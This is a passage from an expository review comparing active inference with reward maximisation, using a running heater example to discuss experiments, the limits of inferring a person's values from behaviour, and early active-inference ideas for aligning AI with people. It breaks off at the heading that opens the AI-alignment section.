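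Keeping the two distributions separate isn't enough if the same rule updates both. After Ana's heater broke, the counting rule could make her preference for warmth match her forecast for the unheated evenings she kept choosing, so that she no longer wanted anything different from what she expected. Junker and colleagues conclude that preferences need their own learning rule, probably not a Bayesian one, since people can dislike a dish after a single bite.

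Preferences can also alter forecasts, as they do in Parr and Friston's second arrangement. If Ana simply multiplied her forecast for an evening without the heater by her preferences and rescaled the result, warmth would get 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and cold 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. She would then expect a warm flat with probability 0.63, when the true figure is 0.3. The more she wanted to be warm, the more confident she would be that the unheated flat would be warm, which most people would call wishful thinking.

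## Do people choose as the theory predicts?

Given Ana's choice between two boilers, someone who matches a preferred mix of evenings would take the unreliable one, while someone who maximises a score would take the reliable one. Experimenters could offer people similar choices to find out which they do. Most experiments on active inference have instead tested whether people will give up reward to learn about their surroundings. Many theories predict that they will, including theories in which people have ordinary rewards, so these results are weak evidence about whether people store their goals as expected outcomes.

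### Choosing between sets of snacks

*Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) came closest to testing the difference. Twenty students in Salzburg went without food for at least three and a half hours and then rated 18 snacks. The experimenters kept the six each student had ranked in the middle. In each of 300 trials, the student chose between two sets of one to four snacks. At the end, the experimenters picked one of these choices at random and gave the student a random snack from the chosen set.

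Active inference predicts that students will prefer larger sets. Suppose a student likes all six snacks equally, so each has a preferred probability of 1/6. A set with one snack has a risk of ln 6, or 1.79. A set of four, each with a probability of 1/4, has a risk of ln(6/4), or 0.41. At a precision of 1, the student picks the set of four 80 percent of the time. Someone with the same tastes who maximises utility has no reason to prefer either set.

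The students tended to choose larger sets. Schwartenbeck and colleagues predicted each student's choices from the average rating of the snacks in a set, the spread of those ratings and the entropy, which here depends only on the number of snacks. Higher entropy made a set more attractive to 16 of the 20 students. In trials where active inference clearly predicted one choice and utility did not, students made the predicted choice 75 percent of the time.

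Schwartenbeck and colleagues then fitted two models to each student's choices, which differed only in whether they included the entropy term. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. The scores in this study are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| Precision | Active inference | Expected utility |
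|---|---|---|
| Estimated for each student | −4,680 | −4,957 |
| The same for everyone | −5,171 | −5,167 |

Active inference won by 276 points and fitted 15 of the 20 students better when the researchers estimated precision for each student, but the models almost tied when everyone had the same precision. One student contributed 182 of the 276 points. Seven of the 20 precision estimates were at the edge of the range the researchers allowed, so a wider range might have changed the scores.

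The utility model fitted five students better. Three of them clearly preferred smaller sets, and the number of snacks made almost no difference to the other two. The comparison therefore mostly shows which students liked variety. Active inference cannot easily describe the three who avoided it, because entropy always makes a set more attractive in that model.

The design also leaves open why the others liked larger sets. Every snack in a set was equally likely, so only adding snacks could raise the entropy, and a student who just liked a fuller screen would have made the same choices. A second experiment has the same problem. In it, 19 students chose between sets of colours and then saw one colour from their set as a square on the screen. They again preferred larger sets, although they had nothing to win.

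Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model could include a bonus for entropy, but they object that the bonus would be ad hoc, whereas active inference requires it. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* (2021) interprets the snack result as showing that surprise minimisation extends utility maximisation rather than opposing it. On that reading, the experiment is evidence of a taste for variety, which is one effect that matching a distribution would have.

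### Paying to find out

Four years later, Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, simulated how an active-inference agent explores. A simulated rat chose between one arm of a maze that always held a small reward and another that sometimes held a large one, without knowing how often. When the large reward was there half the time, the rat tried the uncertain arm for about ten trials and then settled on the safe one. In another maze, the uncertain arm changed at random between good and bad from trial to trial, and a cue showed which it was. The rat checked the cue every time, because what it learned on one trial was useless on the next.

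Real animals also seek information, even when they can't use it. Pigeons prefer an option that gives two pellets over one that gives three if the smaller option signals the outcome in advance. In an experiment by Blanchard and colleagues, monkeys preferred a gamble that revealed its result early, and this preference grew with the amount of water at stake.

The 2019 model did not predict that growth. Expected free energy adds information to reward, so the value of an early signal should stay the same whatever the size of the prize. The simulation matched the monkeys' choices only after the researchers let precision rise with the stakes, from 0.5 to 2. If the revealing gamble scores 0.5 better than the other, the agent chooses it 56 percent of the time at a precision of 0.5 and 73 percent of the time at a precision of 2. Schwartenbeck and colleagues support this change with evidence that rewards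 increase attention, but they made it to fit an existing result.

They also report a mismatch that they did not fix. People value information more when they have more choices left to use it, but the model as they present it doesn't predict this. The standard reward-based analysis can accommodate the effect. *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice* (2025) uses a model in which people compare the average rewards of two options and add a bonus for the one they know less about. If the bonus grows when more choices remain, people are exploring on purpose.

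Reward-based models can also include a liking for information that has no use. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2016) compared a model in which people value information only for its usefulness with one in which they also dislike remaining uncertain. Neither model needed a preference distribution, and the second fitted a large majority of participants better.

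### Apples and brain recordings

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, tested active inference against reinforcement learning while recording the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Twenty-five people made 120 trips through an imaginary forest to collect apples, which they later exchanged for money. One path always gave six apples, while the other gave between zero and twelve, averaging 9.6 on good trips and 2.4 on bad ones. On some trips they could give a ranger one apple to learn which kind of trip it was.

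The researchers fitted three models to each person's choices. One reinforcement-learning model, with two adjustable parameters, learned from results which actions brought rewards. Another, with three parameters, also learned how the forest worked. The active-inference model had five, including separate weights for reward, for information about the current trip and for information about how the paths worked in general. It had the best BIC score, but Zhang and colleagues show the scores in a chart and do not state the size of the gap.

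They emphasise that participants usually paid the ranger, but someone who wanted only apples would do the same once they knew the paths. If good and bad trips are equally common, asking and then taking the better path yields 7.8 apples on average, or 6.8 after paying, compared with 6 for never asking. Paying the ranger is therefore weak evidence that people value information for its own sake.

The comparison also favoured active inference because neither of its rivals had a term for information. A reinforcement-learning model with a bonus for each kind of information would have been a fairer comparison. If log preferences stand in for rewards, as the conversion formula allows, that model would use the same formula as active inference. The formula's success would support the claim that people value information, but it wouldn't show how they store their goals.

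The brain recordings also cannot separate a log preference from a reward, because the two have the same numerical values in the model. Activity in the frontal pole and the middle frontal gyrus, two areas towards the front of the brain, correlated more closely with expected free energy than with reward alone. When people were deciding whether to ask the ranger, activity related to reward appeared before activity related to the combined score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the brain works out reward first and then adds the value of information. Only some of these correlations remained significant after correction for the large number of tests.

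### Beating a simple learner

Other direct comparisons have had mixed results. *Active inference and the two-step task* (Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg, 2022) reanalysed four public datasets from a task in which people have to plan two choices ahead. Active inference better described the two datasets in which people planned more and explored more deliberately.

A model can also beat ordinary reinforcement learning by a wide margin without any preference distribution. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (2026) compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a model based on how animals search for food, in which a forager compares its current option with a threshold instead of comparing all the options with each other. In one experiment, 95 people repeatedly chose between two options whose chances of reward changed. On the Akaike information criterion, a score similar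 to BIC where lower is better, the foraging model scored 14,116.5 and ordinary reinforcement learning 14,746.

Some studies that mention surprise minimisation are about how people learn from results, not about their goals. *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* (2024) examines how people who make two decisions at once work out which of them caused which result. In its model, people choose the explanation that makes the results least surprising. People who pursue ordinary rewards could learn this way. *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds surprise into a reward-based model, where an unexpected outcome is worth less than an expected one. This model matched earlier ones in explaining people's avoidance of risk.

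Researchers have also started to use active inference outside simple laboratory choice tasks. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026) proposes a single model of how drivers notice a threat and swerve or brake, since earlier models covered only particular situations or only response times. Covering more behavior with one model is a good reason to use the theory, but it doesn't show that preferences are prior beliefs, because a driver who wants to avoid a crash behaves much the same whether crashes have a low preferred probability or a large negative reward.

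### Weighing information against reward

In *The utilitarian brain*, Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023) argue that the free energy principle cannot explain decisions unless it includes a separate notion of utility. Doctors design cancer tests to accept many false alarms so that they rarely miss a cancer. A missed cancer is improbable, so its importance comes from the harm it would do. People have also died for political causes that they believed were hopeless. Someone who sees the outline of a large animal at night, which might be a deer or a leopard, usually keeps away instead of trying to reduce their uncertainty.

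These examples are convincing against a theory that equates what people want with what they expect. Hemmatian and colleagues exempt from this criticism models with a separate preference distribution, in which a walker can assign a very low preferred probability to meeting a leopard. They object instead that these models do not reduce preferences to free energy, and so do not unify the brain sciences as Friston had hoped.

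They propose measuring how much each consideration contributes to a choice. In simplified notation, the value of an action a in situation s is:

V(a | s) = w_U × (expected utility after a − utility now) − w_I × KL[p(y | s, a) ‖ p(y | s)]

Here y is an outcome, w_U is the weight on utility and w_I is the weight on prediction error. The divergence measures how far the action moves the outcomes from what the person expected before acting. Researchers would estimate both weights from people's choices in each situation. Hemmatian and colleagues expect utility to matter more when someone picks a restaurant, and information to matter more in a guessing game such as Twenty Questions. They have not yet tested the equation on data.

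Suppose Ana's heater is off, so she expects a warm flat with probability 0.3. Warmth has a utility of 1 and cold has a utility of 0. Switching the heater on raises her expected utility by 0.6 and has a divergence of 0.79. Leaving it off gives zero for both. She switches it on only if w_U is more than about 1.3 times w_I.

A large w_U would be evidence against the view that people act only to reduce prediction error. But we couldn't tell from it whether Ana has a utility function or a preference distribution, because the divergence in this equation measures how far her forecast is from what she expected before, not from what she prefers. Her preference of 0.8 would have to enter through the utility term, as log preferences.

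### Do people store values at all?

Both sides in these comparisons assume that people have a stable ranking of outcomes. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, question this assumption. They define value as a number on a single scale that measures the worth of anything, which would let a brain compare food with free time. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers but doubt that it usually does. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car may take the orange, and someone who has to travel will take the car, without either working out what an orange is worth.

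People can also choose by simple rules. One is to compare options on a single feature, such as the smallest possible gain, and to move on to another feature only if the first doesn't decide the choice. Rules like this reproduce many of the known departures from expected utility, including circular preferences. Measured preferences also change with how researchers ask about them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Hayden and Niv suggest that people and animals often learn directly what to do in a situation. Ana, for example, might have learned only to press the switch on cold evenings, without storing a number for how much she values warmth.

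This is as much a problem for active inference as for reward models, because a preference distribution also puts all outcomes on one scale and so can't represent circular preferences. Schwartenbeck and colleagues point out in the snack paper that preferred probabilities have to add up to one, so no outcome has a value in isolation. They think this brings their theory close to theories in which people judge options only by comparison, but the two are only loosely similar. If Ana adds a third outcome, a stuffy flat, with a probability of 0.1, her probabilities for warm and cold shrink to 0.72 and 0.18, but she still prefers warm to cold by four to one.

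The neural evidence is open to the same doubt. Blanchard and colleagues found that some neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, responded to expected water and others to expected information. The 2019 exploration paper treats this as support for adding the two together. Hayden and Niv caution that activity that varies with value may instead reflect attention, a planned movement or how energetically the animal is about to act.

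Active inference can include habits through a term that favours policies the agent has often used. A model with this term could describe Ana if she presses the switch automatically. But the habit would then explain her behaviour, with little or no contribution from her preference distribution.

### Could any choice count against the theory?

Steven Byrnes (2023) argues in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* that the principle is true by definition of anything that keeps itself intact, bacteria as well as people, and so implies nothing specific about how a human brain works. He does not object to the more specific idea that the cortex predicts its inputs and learns from its errors, because that idea could be false.

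Byrnes also thinks the principle makes simple systems harder to understand. One can describe a thermostat as predicting a constant temperature and making the prediction come true, but it is easier to work out what happens if its spring sticks, or if two thermostats control one heater, by treating it as an ordinary control system. He adds that changing a prediction and changing the world are different learning problems. After a failed prediction, the brain can observe what it should have predicted, but after a failed action, it can't observe which other action would have worked. It therefore needs at least partly different methods for the two problems, and using a single equation obscures this difference.

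*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) agrees that the principle is mathematics that no experiment could refute. But scientists use it to build models of particular systems, and those models can fail. Byrnes had said that reinforcement learning was the normal way to describe an imagined lizard moving between warm and cool places. The reply answers that testing which algorithm better predicts the lizard's movements is ordinary scientific work. It also cites DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which researchers connected neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong and, guided by active inference, gave them feedback that depended on how they played. The cultures appeared to learn within five minutes, while control cultures did not.

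The reply's writer concedes being unconvinced by the usual argument from the free energy principle to agents that minimise expected free energy, and prefers to treat active inference as a theory that the principle only inspired. If so, the principle's necessary truth does not support active inference, which has to be judged by how well its models predict behaviour.

Those models can be so flexible that they fit behaviour too easily. Zhang and colleagues mention the complete class theorem, a result in statistics which implies that any set of choices can be described as ideal Bayesian behaviour under some prior beliefs. They see this as a strength, but it makes the theory harder to test, as Ana's heater shows. At a precision of 1, a preference of 0.28 for warmth would fit someone who heats the flat on 30 percent of evenings, and a preference of 0.98 would fit someone who does so on 90 percent.

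A particular model with its preferences already fixed is much easier to refute. *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles* (2026) fitted three active-inference models to choices simulated with Q-learning, and none fitted well. In *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) likewise present the framework as a source of specific hypotheses about the brain's anatomy and physiology that experiments can test.

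The boilers can be used to test the claim about goals. Suppose an experimenter sees Ana heat her flat on 63 percent of evenings and fits two models at a precision of 1. In the first, she has a preference distribution and chooses by expected free energy, and in the second, she is a noisily rational reward maximiser. Both fit the 63 percent exactly, with a preference of 0.8 in the first and a reward gap of 0.91 between warm and cold in the second. But the preference model predicts that she will choose the unreliable boiler 56 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the reward model. The experimenter would need about 260 such choices to tell the two apart with a 5 percent chance of error either way, and more if Ana's precision were also unknown.

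## Can an observer work out what a person values from what they do?

In the boiler test, the experimenter knew what Ana expected from each boiler. Someone who only sees her heater go on and off doesn't know how well she thinks it works, or how sharply she chooses between plans (her precision). The observer has to infer her preference for warmth, her beliefs and her precision from the same record of evenings. This is inverse active inference, the counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning for a person who acts on prior preferences. Ana's preference isn't identifiable from that record alone, meaning that no amount of watching would single out one value for it.

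### Beliefs and costs that cancel out

Statisticians call a decision rule admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. By the complete class theorem, which appears in Zhang and colleagues' study, any admissible rule is optimal for at least one combination of prior beliefs and a loss function. In *Observing the Observer (I)*, Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010) call finding the right combination the inverse Bayesian decision theory problem, and describe it as ill-posed because the combination is never unique.

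For example, Ana might go away for a winter weekend and be willing to pay up to £50 to keep the heater running so that the pipes don't freeze. She may think that without heating there is a 10 percent chance of a burst pipe that would cost her £500, or a 50 percent chance of one that would cost £100. The expected loss is £50 either way, so her decision is the same. But if she learned that the pipes were certain to burst without heating, she would pay up to £500 in the first case and £100 in the second, so anyone arranging the heating for her would need to know which case applied.

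Friston and colleagues suggest in *What is value* that active inference resolves this duality "in one sense", because it replaces costs with prior beliefs about how the world will change. With only a prior left, theorists have a single way to describe Ana, but an observer learns nothing new about her. Similarly, an observer who recorded the £50 but not the 10 percent and the £500 could not predict her response to a weather warning, although the record would be unique.

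The same happens with the belief that the flat will be warm with probability 0.9, which replaces Ana's reward in their recipe. If the heater wears out, she should lower her forecast but still want warmth just as much. The single belief combines the forecast and the wish, so it doesn't show how much should change. Models that plan with expected free energy keep the forecast separate from a preference distribution, so the duality is then between two unknown distributions instead of an unknown prior and an unknown cost.

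### Six ways to heat a flat 70 percent of the time

The calculation is simplest if Ana considers only her expected log preference, the part of expected free energy that Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, call extrinsic value. She chooses by softmax, as before. With two outcomes, the odds of switching the heater on are then given by:

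ln(odds of "on") = γ × (p_on − p_off) × ln( c / (1 − c) )

Here γ is her precision, p_on and p_off are the probabilities she gives to a warm flat with the heater on and off, and c is her preferred probability of warmth. If p_on is 0.9, p_off is 0.3, c is 0.8 and γ is 1, the right-hand side is 0.6 × ln 4 = 0.83, and she switches the heater on 70 percent of the time.

Now suppose she expects warmth only 60 percent of the time with the heater on, but cares more about being warm, with a preference of 16/17, or about 0.94. The right-hand side is 0.3 × ln 16, which is again 0.83. The observer sees 70 percent in both cases, and the two records would look alike even after a thousand evenings.

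Ana's behaviour depends only on the product of the formula's three unknown factors, so many more combinations are possible. The table lists six that all give 70 percent. The last column shows how often, in each case, Ana would use a new heater that never fails, once she knew that the flat would be warm every evening with it on and three evenings in ten with it off.

| A possible Ana | Warmth she expects: on, off | Preference for warmth | Precision | Use of the new heater |
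|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes warmth, trusts the heater | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.80 | 1 | 73% |
| Loves warmth, doubts the heater | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.94 | 1 | 87% |
| Likes warmth a little, chooses more sharply | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.67 | 2 | 73% |
| Likes cold, thinks the heater cools the flat | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.20 | 1 | 27% |
| Likes cold, tends to pick the worse plan | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.20 | −1 | 73% |
| Doesn't care, heats out of habit | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.50 | 1 | 70% |

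The quickest way to narrow this down is to ask Ana for her forecasts. If she expects the flat to be warm on nine evenings in ten with the heater on, she neither doubts the heater nor thinks it cools the flat. This assumes that she acts on the forecasts she reports and that her preferences haven't already raised them, as they would in Parr and Friston's second arrangement.

The observer can also replace the heater with one Ana trusts and watch the result. If she loved warmth but doubted the old heater, her use rises from 70 to 87 percent. If she already trusted the old one, it rises only to 73 percent. About 75 evenings are enough to tell these cases apart with a 5 percent chance of error either way. The method depends on her preference staying the same while her beliefs change. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe preferences this way, as something an agent carries into any environment. An agent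 that learns its preferences by counting outcomes would not meet this condition, because the new heater would slowly change what it prefers.

A broken heater is a better test for habit than an improved one. With an improved heater, an observer would need about 2,700 evenings, more than seven years, to distinguish 73 percent from 70. If Ana knows that the switch on a broken heater does nothing, a preference for warmth gives her no reason to press it rather than leave it, so the formula predicts that she will press it 50 percent of the time. A habit would keep her at 70 percent, and the observer could tell the difference within about 65 evenings.

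An observer can't tell a mild preference with a precision of 2 from a stronger one with a precision of 1 by watching how Ana responds to different forecasts or new heaters. Under this choice rule, doubling the precision has the same effect as squaring the odds in the preference distribution, for any number of outcomes and in any situation. The observer can therefore fix the precision at 1 and still predict everything Ana chooses. The ambiguity matters only to someone who wants to know how much she cares, for instance to weigh her comfort against her neighbour's.

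The full expected free energy removes this ambiguity. It adds information gain, which doesn't grow as the preference becomes more extreme, so the observer has a fixed unit to compare the preference with. Under the full score, Ana at home switches the heater on 63 percent of the time with a preference of 0.8 and a precision of 1, and 56 percent of the time with a preference of 0.67 and a precision of 2. But the observer now has to be right about which score Ana uses, and a record of one heater doesn't show that. If she uses the full score, switching the heater on 70 percent of the time implies a preference of 0.87, not 0.8.

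How quickly someone decides is also evidence of what they value. In a 2024 study, *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, observers judged how generous other people were from their decisions about sharing money. The study compares the observers with a model in which decisions take longer when the options are closer in value. Speed works well in this study because everyone can see what each option pays. It would not show whether Ana likes warmth and trusts the heater or loves warmth and doubts it. The gap in value between "on" and "off" is 0.83 in both cases, so she should take equally long to decide.

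### Estimating beliefs and costs together

Daunizeau and colleagues argue that the problem becomes manageable when the experimenter commits to a particular form for the person's beliefs and costs and has only a few numbers left to estimate, though they don't claim to solve it in general. They also recommend checking, before collecting data, whether any two of those numbers would affect behaviour in the same way.

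In one of their illustrations, a person has to estimate the average of a noisy signal from as few samples as possible. The experimenter wants to know how strongly the person believed beforehand that the average was near zero, and how averse they are to taking each sample. If the prior belief counts for as much as k samples, the noise has a variance of 1, and the person minimises squared error plus a penalty of c per sample, the best number of samples is 1/√c − k. A person who stops after eight samples might have a weak prior and a strong aversion to sampling (k = 2, c = 0.01), or a strong prior and a weaker aversion (k = 12, c = 0.0025).

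Their estimates differ, however. If the eight samples average 10, the person with the weak prior estimates 8 × 10 / (8 + 2) = 8, and the one with the strong prior estimates 8 × 10 / (8 + 12) = 4. Recording both the estimate and the number of samples therefore separates belief from cost. If the samples had averaged 0.1, the estimates would have been 0.08 and 0.04, and ordinary noise in people's answers would hide the difference. So Daunizeau and colleagues advise using strong signals, just as the observer of Ana's heater does better with a big change in its reliability.

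*Observing the Observer (II)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) applied the method to 19 people's reaction times. Each person heard one of two tones, then identified a picture as a face or a house as quickly as possible. The tone predicted the picture with a reliability that changed over the session. The model of each person contained a belief about how fast this relationship drifts and a loss function that weighed errors against delay. Beliefs changed from trial to trial with what the person had just seen, while the loss function stayed the same, so the order of fast and slow responses carried information about both.

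The researchers compared this model with one in which people assume that the relationship never changes. They had told the participants that it would change, so the model with drift should have fitted better. The data clearly favoured one model for 13 people, and for 12 of them it was the model with drift. The researchers also analysed the two tones separately, and the estimates for the same person agreed better than estimates for different people. Two participants had almost identical distributions of reaction times, but the model's estimates implied that one of them believed the world was much more stable and traded off speed and accuracy differently.

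This shows that an experimenter can sometimes recover beliefs and costs together, in a task where the experimenter controls everything the person sees. But Daunizeau and colleagues fixed the sharpness of people's perception in advance because they couldn't estimate it together with another parameter. In simulated people who assumed a constant relationship, they couldn't recover the strength of the initial belief, because it affected only the first few trials. They also left out the trials on which people made errors, to keep the model simple. Finally, their analysis assumed that people are ideal Bayesian observers. They accept that, because of the complete class theorem, experiments may be unable to refute this assumption, although experiments can compare it with specific non-Bayesian models.

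### Computational phenotyping

Computational phenotyping aims to describe psychiatric patients by the beliefs and preferences behind their symptoms. It fits a model of decision-making to each person's choices and uses the fitted values as a profile. Schwartenbeck and Friston (2016), in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, give a worked example with the T-shaped maze, in which a cue shows which arm holds the reward. They simulated an agent with log preferences of 4 for the reward, −4 for an empty arm and 0 for anything else, and recorded its choices over 128 trials. A fitting program then recovered the agent's preferences and the setting that governs its precision, though the estimates were biased somewhat towards the program's starting assumptions.

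Schwartenbeck and Friston then simulated two groups of eight people who differed only in that precision setting. The program detected this difference and correctly identified each simulated person's group. The researchers stress that the underlying problem is usually ill-posed, so this was a real test of the program. But the same model generated and explained the choices, so the test couldn't show whether the model describes real people accurately.

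The method also takes the person's beliefs about the task as given. The matrices A and B describe the experiment, and C, the preferences, describes the person. If a patient thought the cue was misleading, the program would have to account for the resulting choices by changing the preferences or the precision. In a laboratory maze, experimenters can explain the cue and check that people have understood, but nobody does this for someone choosing a flat, a spouse or a career.

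Some studies of real people estimate beliefs as well. *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world* (2018) used eye tracking to infer people's prior beliefs from where they looked while working out a scene, and related these beliefs to differences in how they searched. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* (2025) modelled people who could act to avoid a bad outcome and had to judge how likely they were to succeed. Its model estimates a utility function together with a prior belief about success, which people update after each attempt. The same prior explained choices in tasks with gains and losses. Using several tasks is a sensible way to tell beliefs from values, because a person's confidence in their own ability shouldn't depend on whether money is being won or lost, but how much they value the money might.

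Habits make it harder to infer what a person values from their behaviour. *Cognitive effort and active inference* (Parr, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) models the Stroop task, in which people have to name the colour of a printed word, such as "red" in blue ink, and ignore what it spells. The model has one number for the strength of the word-reading habit, called demand, and another for how much the person wants to be correct, called motivation. A strong habit with strong motivation produces much the same behaviour as a weak habit with weak motivation.

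They simulated 25 people and tried to recover both numbers from each person's answers and reaction times. They usually recovered motivation well and demand poorly, but they recovered the difference between motivation and demand much more reliably than demand alone. The answers were more informative than the reaction times. People who never made an error were uninformative, because any sufficiently high motivation would explain a perfect score. Similarly, if Ana heats the flat every evening, an observer learns that she cares at least a certain amount but can't put an upper limit on it.

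Outside the laboratory, the observer has to learn the person's model of the world from the same demonstrations. *Learning An Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* (2023), by Ran Wei and colleagues, uses recordings of drivers following another car to estimate both what they expect to happen on the road and which observations they prefer. A driver who keeps a long gap might like long gaps, or might think that the car in front is likely to brake hard. To handle this ambiguity, the method makes an assumption about how accurate drivers' models of the road are. The assumption is reasonable for experienced drivers, who get feedback every second, but less so for decisions that people make once, such as choosing a pension.

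### Simplicity does not pick out the true values

When several explanations fit a person's behavior equally well, Parr and colleagues' method prefers the simplest, though they warn that this isn't always the one that generated the data. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that favoring simplicity isn't enough to identify a person's preferences when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is.

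A person can be described by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and how the world responds, cannot work out the reward function from that knowledge alone, because for any reward function some planner would produce the same behaviour. A machine that tries to serve the person has no safe choice either. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

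Usually a preference for simple theories rescues inference from this kind of result. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the person. To see why it fails, suppose that Ana heats the flat every evening except Friday, when she comes home late and tired. The observer could conclude any of the following:

- She wants nothing, and her planner simply carries out this rule.
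- She wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants to avoid exactly those actions, and she always does the opposite of what she wants.

All three explanations are absurd but very short. A program for each needs only a copy of Ana's rule and a line or two more. No explanation can be much shorter, since any program that captures her wants and her planning can also generate the rule. The explanation we would accept, that she likes warmth but forgets the heater when she is tired, must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann show how much detail this takes using an experiment in which people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

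They argue for this last step but don't prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. The result also depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the correct description of Ana is a single character. The result about reversed values is firmer. The observer can take any explanation and reverse both the wants and the planner by adding a few characters, so simplicity isn't enough to determine whether Ana likes warmth or hates it.

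This is the Ana in the table with a precision of −1. Standard active-inference models exclude her without discussion. Schwartenbeck and colleagues, for example, modelled each student's precision in the snack experiment with a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers and so assumes that people lean towards what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no observation of behaviour could establish them. They think people share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

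Few would object to assuming that Ana tends to choose what she likes, but it's harder to decide how to treat the 30 percent of evenings when she leaves the heater off. If an observer models her as a noisily rational reward maximiser, those evenings are mistakes that a helpful machine should prevent. If she is matching a preference distribution, some of them may be part of what she wants. The choice between active inference and reward maximisation is therefore partly a choice of normative assumption, although experiments like the one with the boilers can provide some evidence.

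### Minds in which goals and beliefs don't come apart

So far, Ana has had a definite preference and definite beliefs, and the observer's problem has been a lack of evidence. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that people are like this. Kulveit, who admits to having no formal training in neuroscience, offers a best guess about the mind based on predictive processing and active inference. In this picture, many small subsystems each track something, such as hunger or social status, and "predict" its desirable level. The resulting prediction error creates the need to act. These motivations affect the world only through a hierarchy of models that also contains the person's beliefs, so motivations and beliefs are almost impossible to separate.

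Kulveit's main example is a person whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering. This person may act in ways that cause failure, because doing so reduces prediction error. An observer who treats actions as evidence of values would conclude that the person values failing. A milder case is a tenant who leaves the heater off because they have come to expect a cold flat.

How serious this problem is depends on whether Ana's mind keeps preferences separate from forecasts. If it does, expecting cold and liking it are different mental states, and the observer can look for evidence to tell them apart. If a single set of predictions serves as both, there may be no difference for better data to reveal.

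Kulveit adds two difficulties. A person's models work only within a certain range, so extending their values to situations outside it may be ill-defined. Ana's wish for warmth, if it is a prediction about flats like hers, may not determine what she would want in a kind of home she can't yet imagine. People's preferences also often depend on simulating other people, because they want their own wants to fit in with the people around them. Watching one person could then be less informative than watching a group of five who know one another.

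A commenter on the post agreed that inferring values is hard but doubted that predictive processing adds to the difficulty, because Jeffrey-Bolker rotation already causes a similar problem in ordinary expected utility theory. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, developed a version of that theory in which people assign probabilities and values to the same things, including their own actions. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out how far a person's preferences determine the two. They don't determine them completely. If we scale the values V so that the average over everything the person thinks possible is zero, the following pair produces exactly the same preferences as P and V:

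P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + kV(A)) and V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + kV(A))

Here k can be any number close enough to zero to keep the probabilities positive. Suppose Ana thinks she is equally likely to have the heater on or off tonight, and expects a warm evening with probability 0.9 if it is on and 0.3 if it is off. A warm evening is worth 2 to her and a cold one −3, which average to zero given her beliefs. With k = −1/4, the rotated Ana expects a warm evening with probability 0.72 if the heater is on and 0.11 if it is off, and values a warm evening at 4 and a cold one at −1.71. Heating is worth 1.5 to the original Ana and not heating −1.5, while for the rotated Ana they are worth 2.4 and −1.09. Both prefer heating. They also agree on every other comparison, and continue to agree when they learn the same things.

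The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone combines Ana's values with different beliefs. Suppose a machine knows that a device would keep the flat warm 45 percent of the time, and must choose between the device and an evening worth zero. With the first set of values, the device is worth −0.75 and the machine should reject it. With the second, it is worth 0.86 and the machine should accept it. Ana's choices can't show which set is right, though in practice her stated forecasts might.

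Kulveit replied that the rotation leads to a somewhat similar problem but is much more limited, because it allows only certain exchanges between probability and value and leaves the structure of the person's decisions intact. The distinction is fair because both versions of Ana want to be warm and heat the flat for that reason, while the person who predicts failure acts against their own interests. But it supports the post's argument only if people act to confirm their predictions. The commenter pointed out that active inference has many versions, and at least one reproduces expected utility planning perfectly and so raises no new difficulty.

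Kulveit gave active inference a 60 percent chance of being a basic design principle of the mind, and predicted that people will tend to take actions that prove their models right even when these actions harm them. If that prediction failed, it could count against active inference. A commenter thought social life could explain such behaviour, because people gain from appearing to have been right, and suggested testing animals that don't live in groups. An animal could push an object towards a target while false feedback made the object seem further back than it was. When accurate feedback returned, an animal that acts to confirm its predictions might first move the object back to where it had believed it to be. It might also do this because it knew the route from there, so the experiment would need to rule that out.

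## What have active-inference researchers proposed for aligning AI with people?

Kulveit worried that people's goals and beliefs may be too entangled to separate. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* proposes using this entanglement to align AI. The plan relies on the claim that "expectations are preferences", so a machine that learned what someone expects of the world would also have learned how to be aligned with them.

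### Learning another person's model

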